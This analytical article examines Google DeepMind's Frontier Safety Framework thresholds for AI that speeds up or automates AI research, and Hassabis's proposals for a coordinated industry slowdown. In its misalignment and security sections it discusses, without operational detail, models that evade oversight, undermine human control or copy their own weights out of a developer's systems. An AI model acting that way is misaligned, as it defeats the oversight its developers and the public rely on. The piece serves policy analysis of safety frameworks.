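# Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Demis Hassabis on slowing down when AI automates AI research

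## The framework and its two thresholds for AI that does AI research

The Frontier Safety Framework is Google DeepMind's published set of rules for finding and reducing severe risks from its most capable AI models. In it, the company lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous without safeguards, and explains how it tests for them and how it responds when a model comes close to one. Some of these capabilities concern weapons, cyber attacks and manipulation. Two concern the work of making AI more capable, which the company calls machine-learning research and development (ML R&D). One is speeding up this work, and the other is taking it over entirely.

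Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework: 1.0 on 17 May 2024, 2.0 on 4 February 2025, 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Version 3.1 was still the newest in late September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. The acknowledgements of the first two versions list Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, among the leaders of the work. Hassabis has said that he favours slowing development near artificial general intelligence (AGI) if the leading developers slow down together. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain.

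Other large developers have similar policies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Google DeepMind was the third frontier developer to adopt such a policy, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 commentary by a member of the governance research group GovAI.

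### From threat model to response plan

The process starts with a threat model, an account of the steps by which an AI model could cause severe harm. In one threat model for AI research, a hostile group steals a model, uses it to speed up its own AI development, and so builds a second system that can help with a biological or cyber attack. Google DeepMind's staff then work out the minimum capability a model would need to make such a chain of events possible, which is called a critical capability level (CCL). Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines CCLs as levels at which models "may pose heightened risk of severe harm" in the absence of safeguards. Google may still release a model that reaches a CCL if the company judges its safeguards good enough.

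Google DeepMind runs early warning evaluations to find out how near a model is to a CCL. These test the specific capabilities in the threat model, and testers give the model tools and extra computing power so that the result reflects what a finished system could do. Under version 1.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company aimed to test its models every time their "effective compute" grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute is a single figure that combines model size, training data, computing power and improvements in algorithms. A sixfold rise corresponds very roughly to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. Later versions of the framework have no fixed interval. Under version 3.1, Google carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, and repeats it for a later version of that model if its capabilities have grown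 enough that the earlier judgement may no longer hold.

A model could still pass a CCL between two rounds of testing, so the company sets an alert threshold a little below each CCL. In version 1.0, the size of this buffer depended on the testing schedule. The company wanted its tests to flag any model before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the CCL. Version 3.1 does not specify the size of the buffer. Google may now base an alert threshold on test results, expert opinion and other information, and may adjust it if progress is faster than expected.

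When a model crosses an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the CCL, with outside experts "as needed", and draw up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards against theft and harmful use of the model. If the model is far from the CCL and its risks remain acceptable, the plan may be just to move the alert threshold.

ML R&D gets one exception in this process. For most dangers, the company has to assume that outsiders may try harder than its own testers to draw out a capability. But it does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does, so it allows itself to judge the two ML R&D thresholds partly by test scores and partly by how much its models already speed up its own researchers.

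Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels (TCLs), which are thresholds below CCLs for capabilities that could cause "significant but not severe" harm. Alert thresholds are also below CCLs, but crossing one means that a model may soon reach a CCL.

### Why faster AI research counts as a danger

In version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind stated that the harm from a model that is good at AI research depends on what the research leads to. The chances of misuse rise if models at that point also have capabilities like those in the other CCLs. Faster research brings those capabilities sooner, but the people who have to prepare for them don't get faster at the same rate. If a dangerous capability is four years away at the present pace, doubling the pace brings it in two, which halves the time for writing laws or building defences. Version 2.0 (2025) describes the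 concern as one about society's ability "to adapt to and govern" powerful AI, with effects that may last a long time.

Theft makes this worse. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, can remove most of its safeguards. Most stolen models give the thief a fixed set of abilities, but one that can do AI research would also give the thief a faster way to build better models. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2.0, recommends particularly high security in this domain on the grounds that uncontrolled spread of such models could make the pace of AI development much harder for society to manage.

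It is unclear how much stolen model weights would speed up a thief's research. In version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind added that it expects acceleration to come from systems of models integrated with workflows, "rather than the model alone". Someone who copied the weights would lack the rest of the system, and Google gives this as a reason against the most expensive security measures at the lower threshold. That seems right, but it doesn't address the worry about the pace of AI research, because Google itself would have both the model and the workflows.

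Full automation raises a further problem, which version 1.0 called the potential for "hyperbolic growth in AI capabilities". In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, while in hyperbolic growth each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling took twelve months and each later one took half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into 24 months. Real research would hit limits such as the supply of chips long before that, but growth could still accelerate because better AI does better AI research, which produces better AI, and no human researcher has to keep up. Versions 2.0 onwards drop the phrase but keep the concern, warning that an actor with enough computing power could get far beyond the other CCLs in a short time. From version 3.0 the warning covers "an actor (or AI systems)".

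In version 2.0, Google DeepMind also wrote that the risks at these thresholds may call for measures beyond model security and safeguards on use, so that safety work and social institutions can keep adapting as AI development accelerates. It said it was researching what those measures might be. This passage was in a section on future work, which versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't have.

### The thresholds in each version

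All four versions have a lower threshold for acceleration and a higher one for automation. Their names and their wording have changed.

| Version | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Where ML R&D sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (17 May 2024) | **Level 1:** could significantly accelerate research at a leading laboratory if widely deployed. Example: 3x the pace of algorithmic progress | **Level 2:** could fully automate the AI research pipeline "at a fraction of human labor costs" | One of four domains, all about misuse |
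| 2.0 (4 February 2025) | **Uplift level 1:** "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially. Example: 2x the 2020–2024 rate | **Autonomy level 1:** can fully automate the pipeline at a cost competitive with humans who use AI tools | Under misuse, next to weapons and cyber attack |
| 3.0 (22 September 2025) | **Acceleration level 1:** "has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially above "historical rates". No number | **Automation level 1:** can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable all-inclusive cost | A domain of its own |
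| 3.1 (17 April 2026) | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 | A domain shared with misalignment |

Version 3.0 dropped the word "can" from the lower threshold, so a model reaches it later. Suppose Google finishes training a model that could double the pace of AI progress, but nobody has used it yet. Under version 2.0, the model crosses the threshold the day training ends. Under version 3.0, it crosses only after researchers have adopted it and the extra progress has become visible, which could take months. The newer test is easier to check because it depends on what has happened rather than on a forecast, but any advance warning has to come from the alert threshold. The higher threshold still depends on what a model "can" do.

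Google DeepMind also removed the multiplier from the lower threshold. The earlier figures of 3x and 2x were examples rather than hard limits, but each indicated roughly how large an effect the company had in mind.

The two figures also measure different things. The 3x in version 1.0 refers to algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, while the 2x in version 2.0 refers to AI progress as a whole, which also comes from more computing power and more data. An illustration with assumed numbers shows how they relate. Let algorithms supply half of all AI progress, and let the contributions simply add up. If the pace of algorithmic progress triples and everything else stays the same, the overall pace is

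0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2

times what it was. On this assumption the examples in the first two versions coincide, provided that the starting pace is also the 2020–2024 rate. If algorithms supply only a quarter of progress, the same tripling gives 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 = 1.5. The model then matches the example in version 1.0 and falls short of the one in version 2.0, and algorithmic progress would have to run at five times its old pace to double the total.

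Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, arithmetic no longer determines whether the threshold is met, because whether 1.5 or 2 is enough depends on the meaning of "substantially", which Google does not define. The baseline is also less precise. "Historical rates" could mean 2020–2024 or the last few years before the assessment, and in the second case any speedup from AI tools during those years would raise the bar. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, the announcement of version 3.0, that the company had "sharpened" its CCL definitions to pick out the most critical threats. The definition of this threshold is sharper in that Google now requires an actual effect on progress, but it is vaguer about how large the effect must be. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Google DeepMind safety report from October 2026, records no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI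 R&D.

Version 2.0 changed the higher threshold's cost requirement, and version 3.0 changed its scope. Under version 1.0, a system had to do all the research for much less money than human staff. Under version 2.0, a system that did so at the same cost could qualify, although the human staff in the comparison now had AI tools, which makes them harder to match. Version 3.0 still required roughly equal cost but replaced the "AI R&D pipeline" with the work of "any team of researchers at Google" focused on improving AI capabilities. This is more concrete because Google can check whether a model could replace each team. The word "any" is somewhat ambiguous. It most naturally means every team, so a model would stay below the threshold as long as one team still needed its people. If it means at least one team, a model would reach the threshold much sooner.

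### From misuse to misalignment

Versions 1.0 and 2.0 treated ML R&D as a misuse risk, in which someone with bad intentions gets hold of the model. Google DeepMind gave ML R&D its own domain in version 3.0, keeping that concern and adding two that don't depend on a malicious person. A model this capable may be better able to undermine human control, and because it is useful, developers have a reason to deploy it more widely, which raises the risk. Flynn and colleagues tied the change to misalignment, the possibility that a model acts in ways its developers did not intend. They pointed to the potential for "undirected action" at these levels and to the likelihood that developers will use such models to build and release AI. On this view, a model can be dangerous while it is still inside Google, and from version 3.0 the company's duties at these thresholds extend to some internal uses.

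Until then, the framework had handled misalignment separately. Version 2.0 had two CCLs for "instrumental reasoning", roughly the ability to plan steps towards a goal. A model reached the first if it understood its own situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that Google could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reached the second if this was still true when Google monitored its outputs, including its written reasoning. Version 3.0 kept both levels only as illustrations.

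In version 3.1, Google DeepMind merged the two subjects, turned the first of these levels almost word for word into the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL, and dropped the second. It also moved the remaining threshold from the class for severe harm to the class for significant harm, which looks like a demotion. But it added regular risk assessments for this threshold, whereas version 3.0 had no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable. The GovAI commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this arguably the most important TCL to get right, but describes its definition as "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached the level.

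The merged domain has no TCL for research speed. A model that makes Google's researchers somewhat faster and is not especially good at evading oversight reaches neither a TCL nor a CCL.

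## What Google undertakes to do when a threshold is reached

When a model reaches one of the ML R&D thresholds, Google's two main responses are to protect the weights against theft and to put safeguards on how customers and its own staff use the model. Version 1.0 described five levels of security and four levels of safeguards but didn't assign any of them to a threshold. Version 2.0 assigned a security level to each ML R&D threshold and replaced the graded safeguards with a single review process. The later versions extended that review to some of the company's internal work.

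### Protecting the weights

The security levels come from RAND, an American research institute. They grade the protection of model weights by the attackers that protection should withstand. A developer at level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and malicious insiders. At level 4, it can probably stop most routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies. Level 5, the highest, is meant to stop the operations those agencies care about most.

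Since version 2.0, Google has recommended level 3 at the acceleration threshold and level 4 at the automation threshold. These are the strictest recommendations in the framework. For weapons, cyber attack and manipulation, Google now recommends level 2+, which is RAND's level 2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers.

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 also give examples of what the levels may involve. Level 3 may include measures that prevent any employee from accessing the weights single-handedly, and controls on data leaving the company's systems. Level 4 adds isolation of the weights and stronger data centre security. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level but not its lists of concrete measures. There is a fair reason for this, since RAND warns against treating the lists as a complete standard, but it leaves outsiders with little to check, and two companies could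 both aim for level 4 and end up with quite different defences.

Security also slows research down. A researcher who needs a colleague's approval to open a model's weights gets less done, and at the top level in version 1.0 people generally could not reach the weights at all. How much slowdown Google accepts depends on the danger. For cyber attack, it thinks higher security is probably not worth the slowdown, because defenders can use AI too. At the acceleration threshold it accepts some slowdown. At the automation threshold it recommends "exceptional security" even if this slows innovation substantially, because there may be no effective defence against what a thief could build with the model.

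Google acknowledges that RAND did not design its scale specifically for the ML R&D thresholds, but calls it the most useful reference in this area. The same measures should also stop a model from copying itself out of Google's systems. That could be harder than stopping a thief, because a model working as a researcher inside Google may already have access that an outsider would have to break in to get.

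### Safeguards on use

The second response centres on the safety case, a written argument that a model's risk is acceptable. Under version 3.1, staff first build safeguards and test them. For a model that can do AI research, these may include limits on what it can access, monitoring, audits and training in how it should behave. Staff then estimate the remaining risk, including the chance that outsiders or the model itself will get around the safeguards. If the model has reached a CCL, they also write a safety case, and Google deploys it only after "the appropriate governance function" has accepted the risk.

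Under version 2.0, this review applied only to general public releases. That left a large gap, because a model that automates AI research is likely to do so inside the company that built it. Stein-Perlman (2024) had pointed out in *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious* that version 1.0 did not specify whether "deployment" included internal use. Rohin Shah, one of the framework's developers, replied that it meant external deployment, and that ML R&D would require thinking about internal use as well.

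In version 3.0, sixteen months after the first version, Google DeepMind extended the review to "large scale internal deployments" at the ML R&D thresholds. Version 3.1 changes this to "high-risk internal deployments", meaning internal uses that could enable severe harm, and gives automating ML R&D as an example. The new wording covers a team of ten that hands its research over to a model, which may not have counted as large-scale. But Google could now give a model to thousands of employees without this review if it judged their use low-risk. For these two thresholds the change looks like an improvement, since the danger depends more on what the model does than on how many people use it.

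The acceleration threshold still has a timing problem. A model reaches it only once it "has been used" to accelerate AI progress, and at Google most of that use would be internal. The use that takes a model over the threshold therefore happens before a safety case is required. The alert threshold and the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL may bring in safeguards earlier, but under version 3.1 only reaching a CCL makes a safety case mandatory.

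Google also gives no figure for an acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and all twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Whether Google's reviewers approve a model could depend on the figure they have in mind. One commenter under Stein-Perlman's post thought that careful use of existing methods could keep the risk from deploying a future tier of more dangerous models below 5%, but that getting below 1% would probably take something stronger.

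### What could stop development

Google's wording on what happens when safeguards are not ready has changed, and so has its wording on other developers.

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | Dependence on other developers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Google "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests | No statement |
| 2.0 | The response plan "may involve" a hold on deployment or development | Some measures protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt them, and Google's own adoption "may depend" on whether others do |
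| 3.0 | No sentence about a hold. A test of acceptable risk | Keeps the first claim, drops the second |
| 3.1 | As in 3.0 | As in 3.0 |

Version 1.0 had the strongest wording. Even the added protocols had to ensure that no model reached a critical capability level (CCL) without appropriate security. But no threshold had a specified security level, so nobody outside Google could tell what "appropriate" meant. Google DeepMind added the levels in version 2.0 but also made the hold optional. No version has had both a firm hold and a stated security level.

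Versions 3.0 and 3.1 set two conditions for judging the risk from a model at an ML R&D threshold acceptable. First, safeguards on the model's use must reduce the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. This condition applies to external release and the internal uses described above, but "not further development". Second, the security of the model's weights must be adequate, and this condition does apply to development. Google can meet it by reaching the recommended security level or by judging its security adequate on other grounds. It might find that its security matches that of other models with similar capabilities, or that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

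Under this test, only weak security could stop Google from developing a model further. Suppose Google has a model at the automation threshold and protects it at level 3, one below the recommended level 4. If a rival protects a similar model at level 3, Google can pass by pointing to the rival. A rival with the same rule could pass by pointing to Google, and neither would ever have to reach level 4. If nobody else has such a model, Google has to reach level 4 or find some other reason to call its security adequate. The rule therefore loosens as rivals catch up, which is also when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could lower standards across the industry.

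The framework has no explicit instruction to stop development, even if a model fails the test. Google lists the conditions under which it will deem the risk acceptable for further development, and readers have to infer that development would otherwise end. Version 3.1 is firmer than version 3.0 in one respect. Google used to introduce these conditions with "for example", which left room for others, and it has removed that phrase.

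The review of internal use could also slow development indirectly. If reviewers rejected the safety case for using a model to automate ML R&D, human researchers could keep improving the model but could not hand their work over to it. That would break the loop in which AI research produces models that are better at AI research, so this review may matter more for slowing development than the rule on development itself.

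The framework sets a clearer condition for public release than for development. Version 3.1 lets Google skip the full assessment only for small releases to groups such as trusted testers, and only if reviewers would accept the risk even for a model that had reached a threshold. On 30 September 2026, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google had already trained the model by then, so the decision shows that it has held back a release but is not evidence of a pause in development.

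### Why Google wants the whole field to act

Google's argument for collective action works best for theft, because the harm from a stolen model does not depend on which company lost it. If five companies have equally capable models, a thief needs only one and will go for the easiest target, so better security at one company mostly sends the thief to another. That security also slows the careful company's research, and it may fall behind companies that are less careful. Society then has about the same risk of theft and a less careful company in the lead. This is why Google writes that level 4 "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

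The argument assumes that the models are about equally capable. If Google's model is well ahead of the others, a thief can't get an equally capable one elsewhere, and Google's security matters a lot even if nobody else improves theirs. The first company to reach the automation threshold would be in this position, at least for a while. The argument also fails for a model that copies itself out of Google's systems, since weak security at another company doesn't make that more likely or less harmful.

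It is weaker again for the oversight of a company's own models, because stopping a model at Google from causing harm doesn't send the danger to another company. Assume that five companies each face a 2% chance per year that one of their own models does severe damage, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one such event in a year is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

If Google alone eliminated its risk, the figure would be

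1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%.

Google's oversight removes roughly its own fifth of the total risk, whatever the other four companies do. Google DeepMind wrote in version 2.0 of the framework that effective protection against models that deliberately undermine human control requires safeguards on all AI systems with critical capabilities. That is true of the total risk, and it gives Google a reason to press the other companies to act, but not to wait for them. The strongest objection is that oversight also takes time and money, so a company that does more of it may lose its lead to one that does less. The strength of this objection depends on how much time and money oversight takes, and monitoring a company's own models may well take less than keeping its engineers away from the weights.

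When Google staff judge safeguards against misuse, they may consider what other companies' public models can do and how well those companies protect them. The corresponding lists for ML R&D don't include this comparison, which appears only in the part on security.

Google dropped a much broader sentence after version 2.0, under which its adoption of "the protocols described in this Framework" could depend on other organisations. Those protocols included testing and safety cases as well as security. Google can no longer use that sentence as an excuse for skipping measures that help even when only one company adopts them. For the security of model weights, though, the option of matching comparable models has much the same effect as the old sentence.

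Neither security nor oversight deals with the pace of AI research. If Google slowed down and its rivals did not, society would gain little time to prepare. Hassabis's proposal for a joint slowdown is meant to address this problem.

### How firm the commitments are

Stein-Perlman mainly complained that version 1.0 contained no commitments. Google often wrote that it would "aim" to do things, never that it would "commit" to them, and did not specify which safeguards would follow from which test results. Shah replied that the science was early and that Google preferred to try the framework out and fix its problems first. Shah added that the company was already running the tests without a formal promise, and that its leaders take commitments seriously and choose them carefully. Later versions partly support this reply, because Google added security levels and a review of internal use. But after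 this trial period, the framework contained no sentence about a hold.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group focused on the risk of human extinction from AI, reviewed version 2.0 alongside four other companies' policies. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that these policies fall short of basic risk assessment in mature fields, where the worst possible accident is far smaller and the system being assessed can't interfere with the assessment. Stelling and colleagues suggest that low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they also calculated that a company with the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, while the median was 18%. Companies could therefore raise their scores considerably by adopting each other's practices, without waiting for better science.

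Google DeepMind did particularly badly on risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, scoring 11% against a median of 20%. Version 2.0 named three internal councils that might approve response plans, including one for AGI safety, but since version 3.0 Google has referred only to the appropriate governance "function" or "bodies". Version 3.1 adds a section on governance. GovAI's commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the update an improvement overall but notes that this section leaves out who can block a deployment and what happens when internal teams disagree.

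Stelling and colleagues scored published text, and a company's actual procedures may be better than its documents, though outsiders can't easily check. In August 2026 Google moved its 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports concern that the team would lose access and independence. It is unclear from the framework whether the move affects the people who review safety cases.

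California's SB-53 may now give companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues report that the law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own. They add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A company that broke a promise to pause would be easier to penalise than one that had written only that it "may" pause. There is no direct evidence that this is why Google dropped its sentence about a hold.

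Anthropic once made a firmer promise than any of Google's. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic dropped this promise in the version that Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February. It argued that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has a section of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the one in METR's comparison, is more explicit. OpenAI undertakes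 to halt development of a model that reaches its highest risk level until it has specified adequate safeguards. It may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, but it must confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective. Google has no such duty to tell the public when it relies on a rival's weaker security.

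## Hassabis's case for slowing down together

Hassabis discussed a pause in March 2022, two years before Google DeepMind had its Frontier Safety Framework. On the company's podcast, the presenter Hannah Fry asked him whether DeepMind had a responsibility to stop at some point, and he replied, "Potentially." He thought that once AI came close to AGI, it might be best to "pause the pushing of the performance of these systems" so that the world's best mathematicians could work out the systems' limits. At the time he expected AGI within a decade or two. It is unclear whether he meant a pause by DeepMind or by everyone, but he didn't make it depend on what other developers did.

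That condition was among his reasons for rejecting a pause in 2023. In March of that year, an open letter called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Hassabis refused to sign. He explained why in Mallaby's biography *The Infinity Machine* (2026), which is quoted at length in *williamkiely's shortform*, a series of forum posts. He said a pause by the signatories alone was no use "because you need the whole world to pause, including China", and that nobody had a way to monitor it.

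He also thought a long pause could make things worse. Chips and data centres would keep improving, so after ten years a gifted programmer with a home computer might have the computing power of a data centre. The few leading developers, who at least know each other, would then face competition from almost anyone. This argument applies to long pauses that don't restrict hardware, even if every developer joins, but it applies much less to a slowdown of a year or two.

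In February 2025, Hassabis told Axios that racing makes it harder to keep AI safe, and that rules work only when most nations agree to them (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025).

In an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, Hassabis said he would back a pause if every company and country joined it. This was probably the Davos conversation that Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) dates to 20 January 2026. In a debate with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in Davos that month, Hassabis said that after AGI "we would be in uncharted territory", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. But he also said that Google DeepMind was "getting used to shipping our models more and more quickly", according to Versolexis's transcript.

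In a June 2026 talk published by Stanford GSB (2026), Hassabis spoke of a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs and called for regulation quick enough to keep up. Leodex's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that he expected AGI by 2030, give or take a year. Also in June, he and Amodei called for a US-led coalition on AI rules at a private lunch at the G7 summit. No binding commitments resulted, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

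### The plan of July 2026

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis published an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, with a proposal for an organisation that could coordinate a slowdown. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates brokers in the United States. As Deutscher (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, explains, FINRA is a non-profit that lives on money from the firms it regulates and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The plan in Hassabis's essay works like this:

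1. The United States sets up a standards body for frontier AI. Most of the money comes from industry, and the board includes independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.
2. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores high enough counts as a frontier model, and its developer becomes a "Frontier Lab". Weaker models from startups or universities are exempt.
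3. Frontier Labs voluntarily share new models with the body up to 30 days before release. It tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyber attack and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Labs help to write the tests at first, but later the body writes its own and keeps them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a legal condition for deploying a frontier model in the US market.
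5. If the situation becomes serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown.

Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that most of the watchdog's board members should be independent and that he hoped to have the watchdog running before the end of the year.

Hassabis mentions a slowdown in only one clause of the essay, where he writes that the approach could be "ratcheted up", "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He doesn't say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary. The board is the obvious candidate, but it could also be the US government or the labs, and these would probably decide very differently.

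The essay also gives no trigger beyond "the seriousness of the situation". Hassabis may have left this open on purpose. He told Mallaby it isn't realistic to create "bright-line principles years in advance", because people will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. That is a reasonable argument against a fixed test score, but an awkward one for the head of a company that publishes critical capability levels. It also doesn't explain why the essay leaves out who decides.

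Hassabis does not name automated AI research as a trigger. He mentions "recursively self-improving systems", meaning AI that helps to build better AI, as a danger "on the horizon" that will need strong safeguards. He doesn't list them among the areas for testing, although the body could add them under "other high-risk domains".

The plan also has a gap here, because its only mandatory part concerns release. A lab could use a new model to run its own research for months and share nothing with the standards body until it wanted to sell the model or its successor. Google's framework now requires a safety case for some internal uses of this kind, so Hassabis's proposal for the industry is weaker on internal use than his company's rules.

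It is also unclear whether a slowdown would be binding. A body that could keep a model off the US market would have strong leverage over any company that sells there, and might use it to enforce an agreement. But Hassabis doesn't propose this, and "coordinating" could mean only arranging a voluntary agreement.

At first, the rules would affect other countries through the US market. They would apply to any frontier model in the United States, wherever its developer is based and whether or not its weights are public. Hassabis hopes shared international standards would follow, but he doesn't describe how other governments would get a say in a slowdown.

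### Why a developer would not slow down alone

Hassabis thinks that people can solve the technical problems of AI safety, "but only if we give ourselves the time and space". He writes that advances are "outpacing our understanding of the technology", and that even experts disagree about what will happen. If that is right, extra time before AGI would be valuable because researchers could use it to learn how the systems behave and how to control them. Slowing down would delay some benefits, such as new medicines, but society may not be able to undo a loss of control.

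A developer that slows down alone buys very little of this time. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and stops for a year. The rival reaches the same level after three months and carries on. When the first company starts again, it is nine months behind, and the frontier has lost only three months. As a rule,

delay to the frontier = the shorter of the pause and the lead.

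If several companies are level, a pause by one achieves almost nothing except to put that company behind. As with costly security, this may leave a less careful company in the lead.

The rule assumes that rivals don't slow down in response and don't depend on the leader's research. If they copied most of their methods from the leader, its pause would slow them too. Such copying probably matters less than it used to. Hassabis told Semafor, in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure now stops companies from sharing some of their research as openly as before.

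The same rule applies to a joint slowdown. If the five leading companies act together, what matters is their lead over the sixth. A group that is a year ahead of everyone else could slow down by a year before an outsider caught up. So not every company in the world has to join, as Hassabis's answer to Chang implied, but the smaller the group, the less time it can gain.

### From the essay to the talks among the labs

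People who seldom agree welcomed the essay. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, preferred its proposal to direct government regulation. Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission.

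Altman proposed an international forum, led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries as well as companies. They would have to comply to get access to frontier models and markets, according to Axios's *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block unsafe models, much as the US aviation regulator can ground aircraft. Both men and Hassabis wanted outsiders to test models before release, according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, but they disagreed about how much power the federal government should have. Hassabis's body would start with the least direct government control.

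Also in July, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement that deals with automated AI research much more directly than Hassabis did. The 1,386 signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, because the world currently "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They did not ask for the slowdown itself. Hassabis skipped this step, but a body can't coordinate a slowdown unless it can check whether the labs are slowing down. One signatory added that the work has to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

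On 5 August, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the company. Hassabis said that AGI was "close at hand" and that leaving daily operations would let him concentrate on its wider development, according to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026).

The debate about slowing down intensified on 12 September, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps, which Cheng (2026) summarises in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to bring authoritarian states into the agreement. Musk and Altman endorsed the essay within hours. Hassabis followed that evening, writing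 that the details needed work but "the direction is correct for meeting this critical moment", as Berkowitz (2026) quotes him in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. He did not announce any slowdown at Google.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were by then discussing a joint standards body, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*), so at least one large developer might not join.

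By late September the three companies intended to start the body without government oversight, by the end of the year or in early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Government oversight had been a central part of Hassabis's design. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the body's proposed name and reports that it would still follow the FINRA model. Unlike FINRA, though, it would have no government agency above it. It is unclear whether the body could coordinate a slowdown, or what it could do to a member that ignored one.

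### Objections

A company that promises to slow down if everyone else does doesn't have to do anything until everyone else agrees. On the day Amodei's essay was published, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules to their own advantage.

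By Hassabis's reasoning, daring a company to slow down alone proves little, because a sincere company and a cynical one would both refuse. They would differ in how hard they worked for an agreement, and Hassabis has a fair record of working for one. Axios reports that he spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and other labs before he published, and the July plan asks for agreement among the Frontier Labs rather than every company and country. But Google has not said what evidence would lead it to ask for a slowdown. It could publish that today without giving up much or needing anyone else's agreement.

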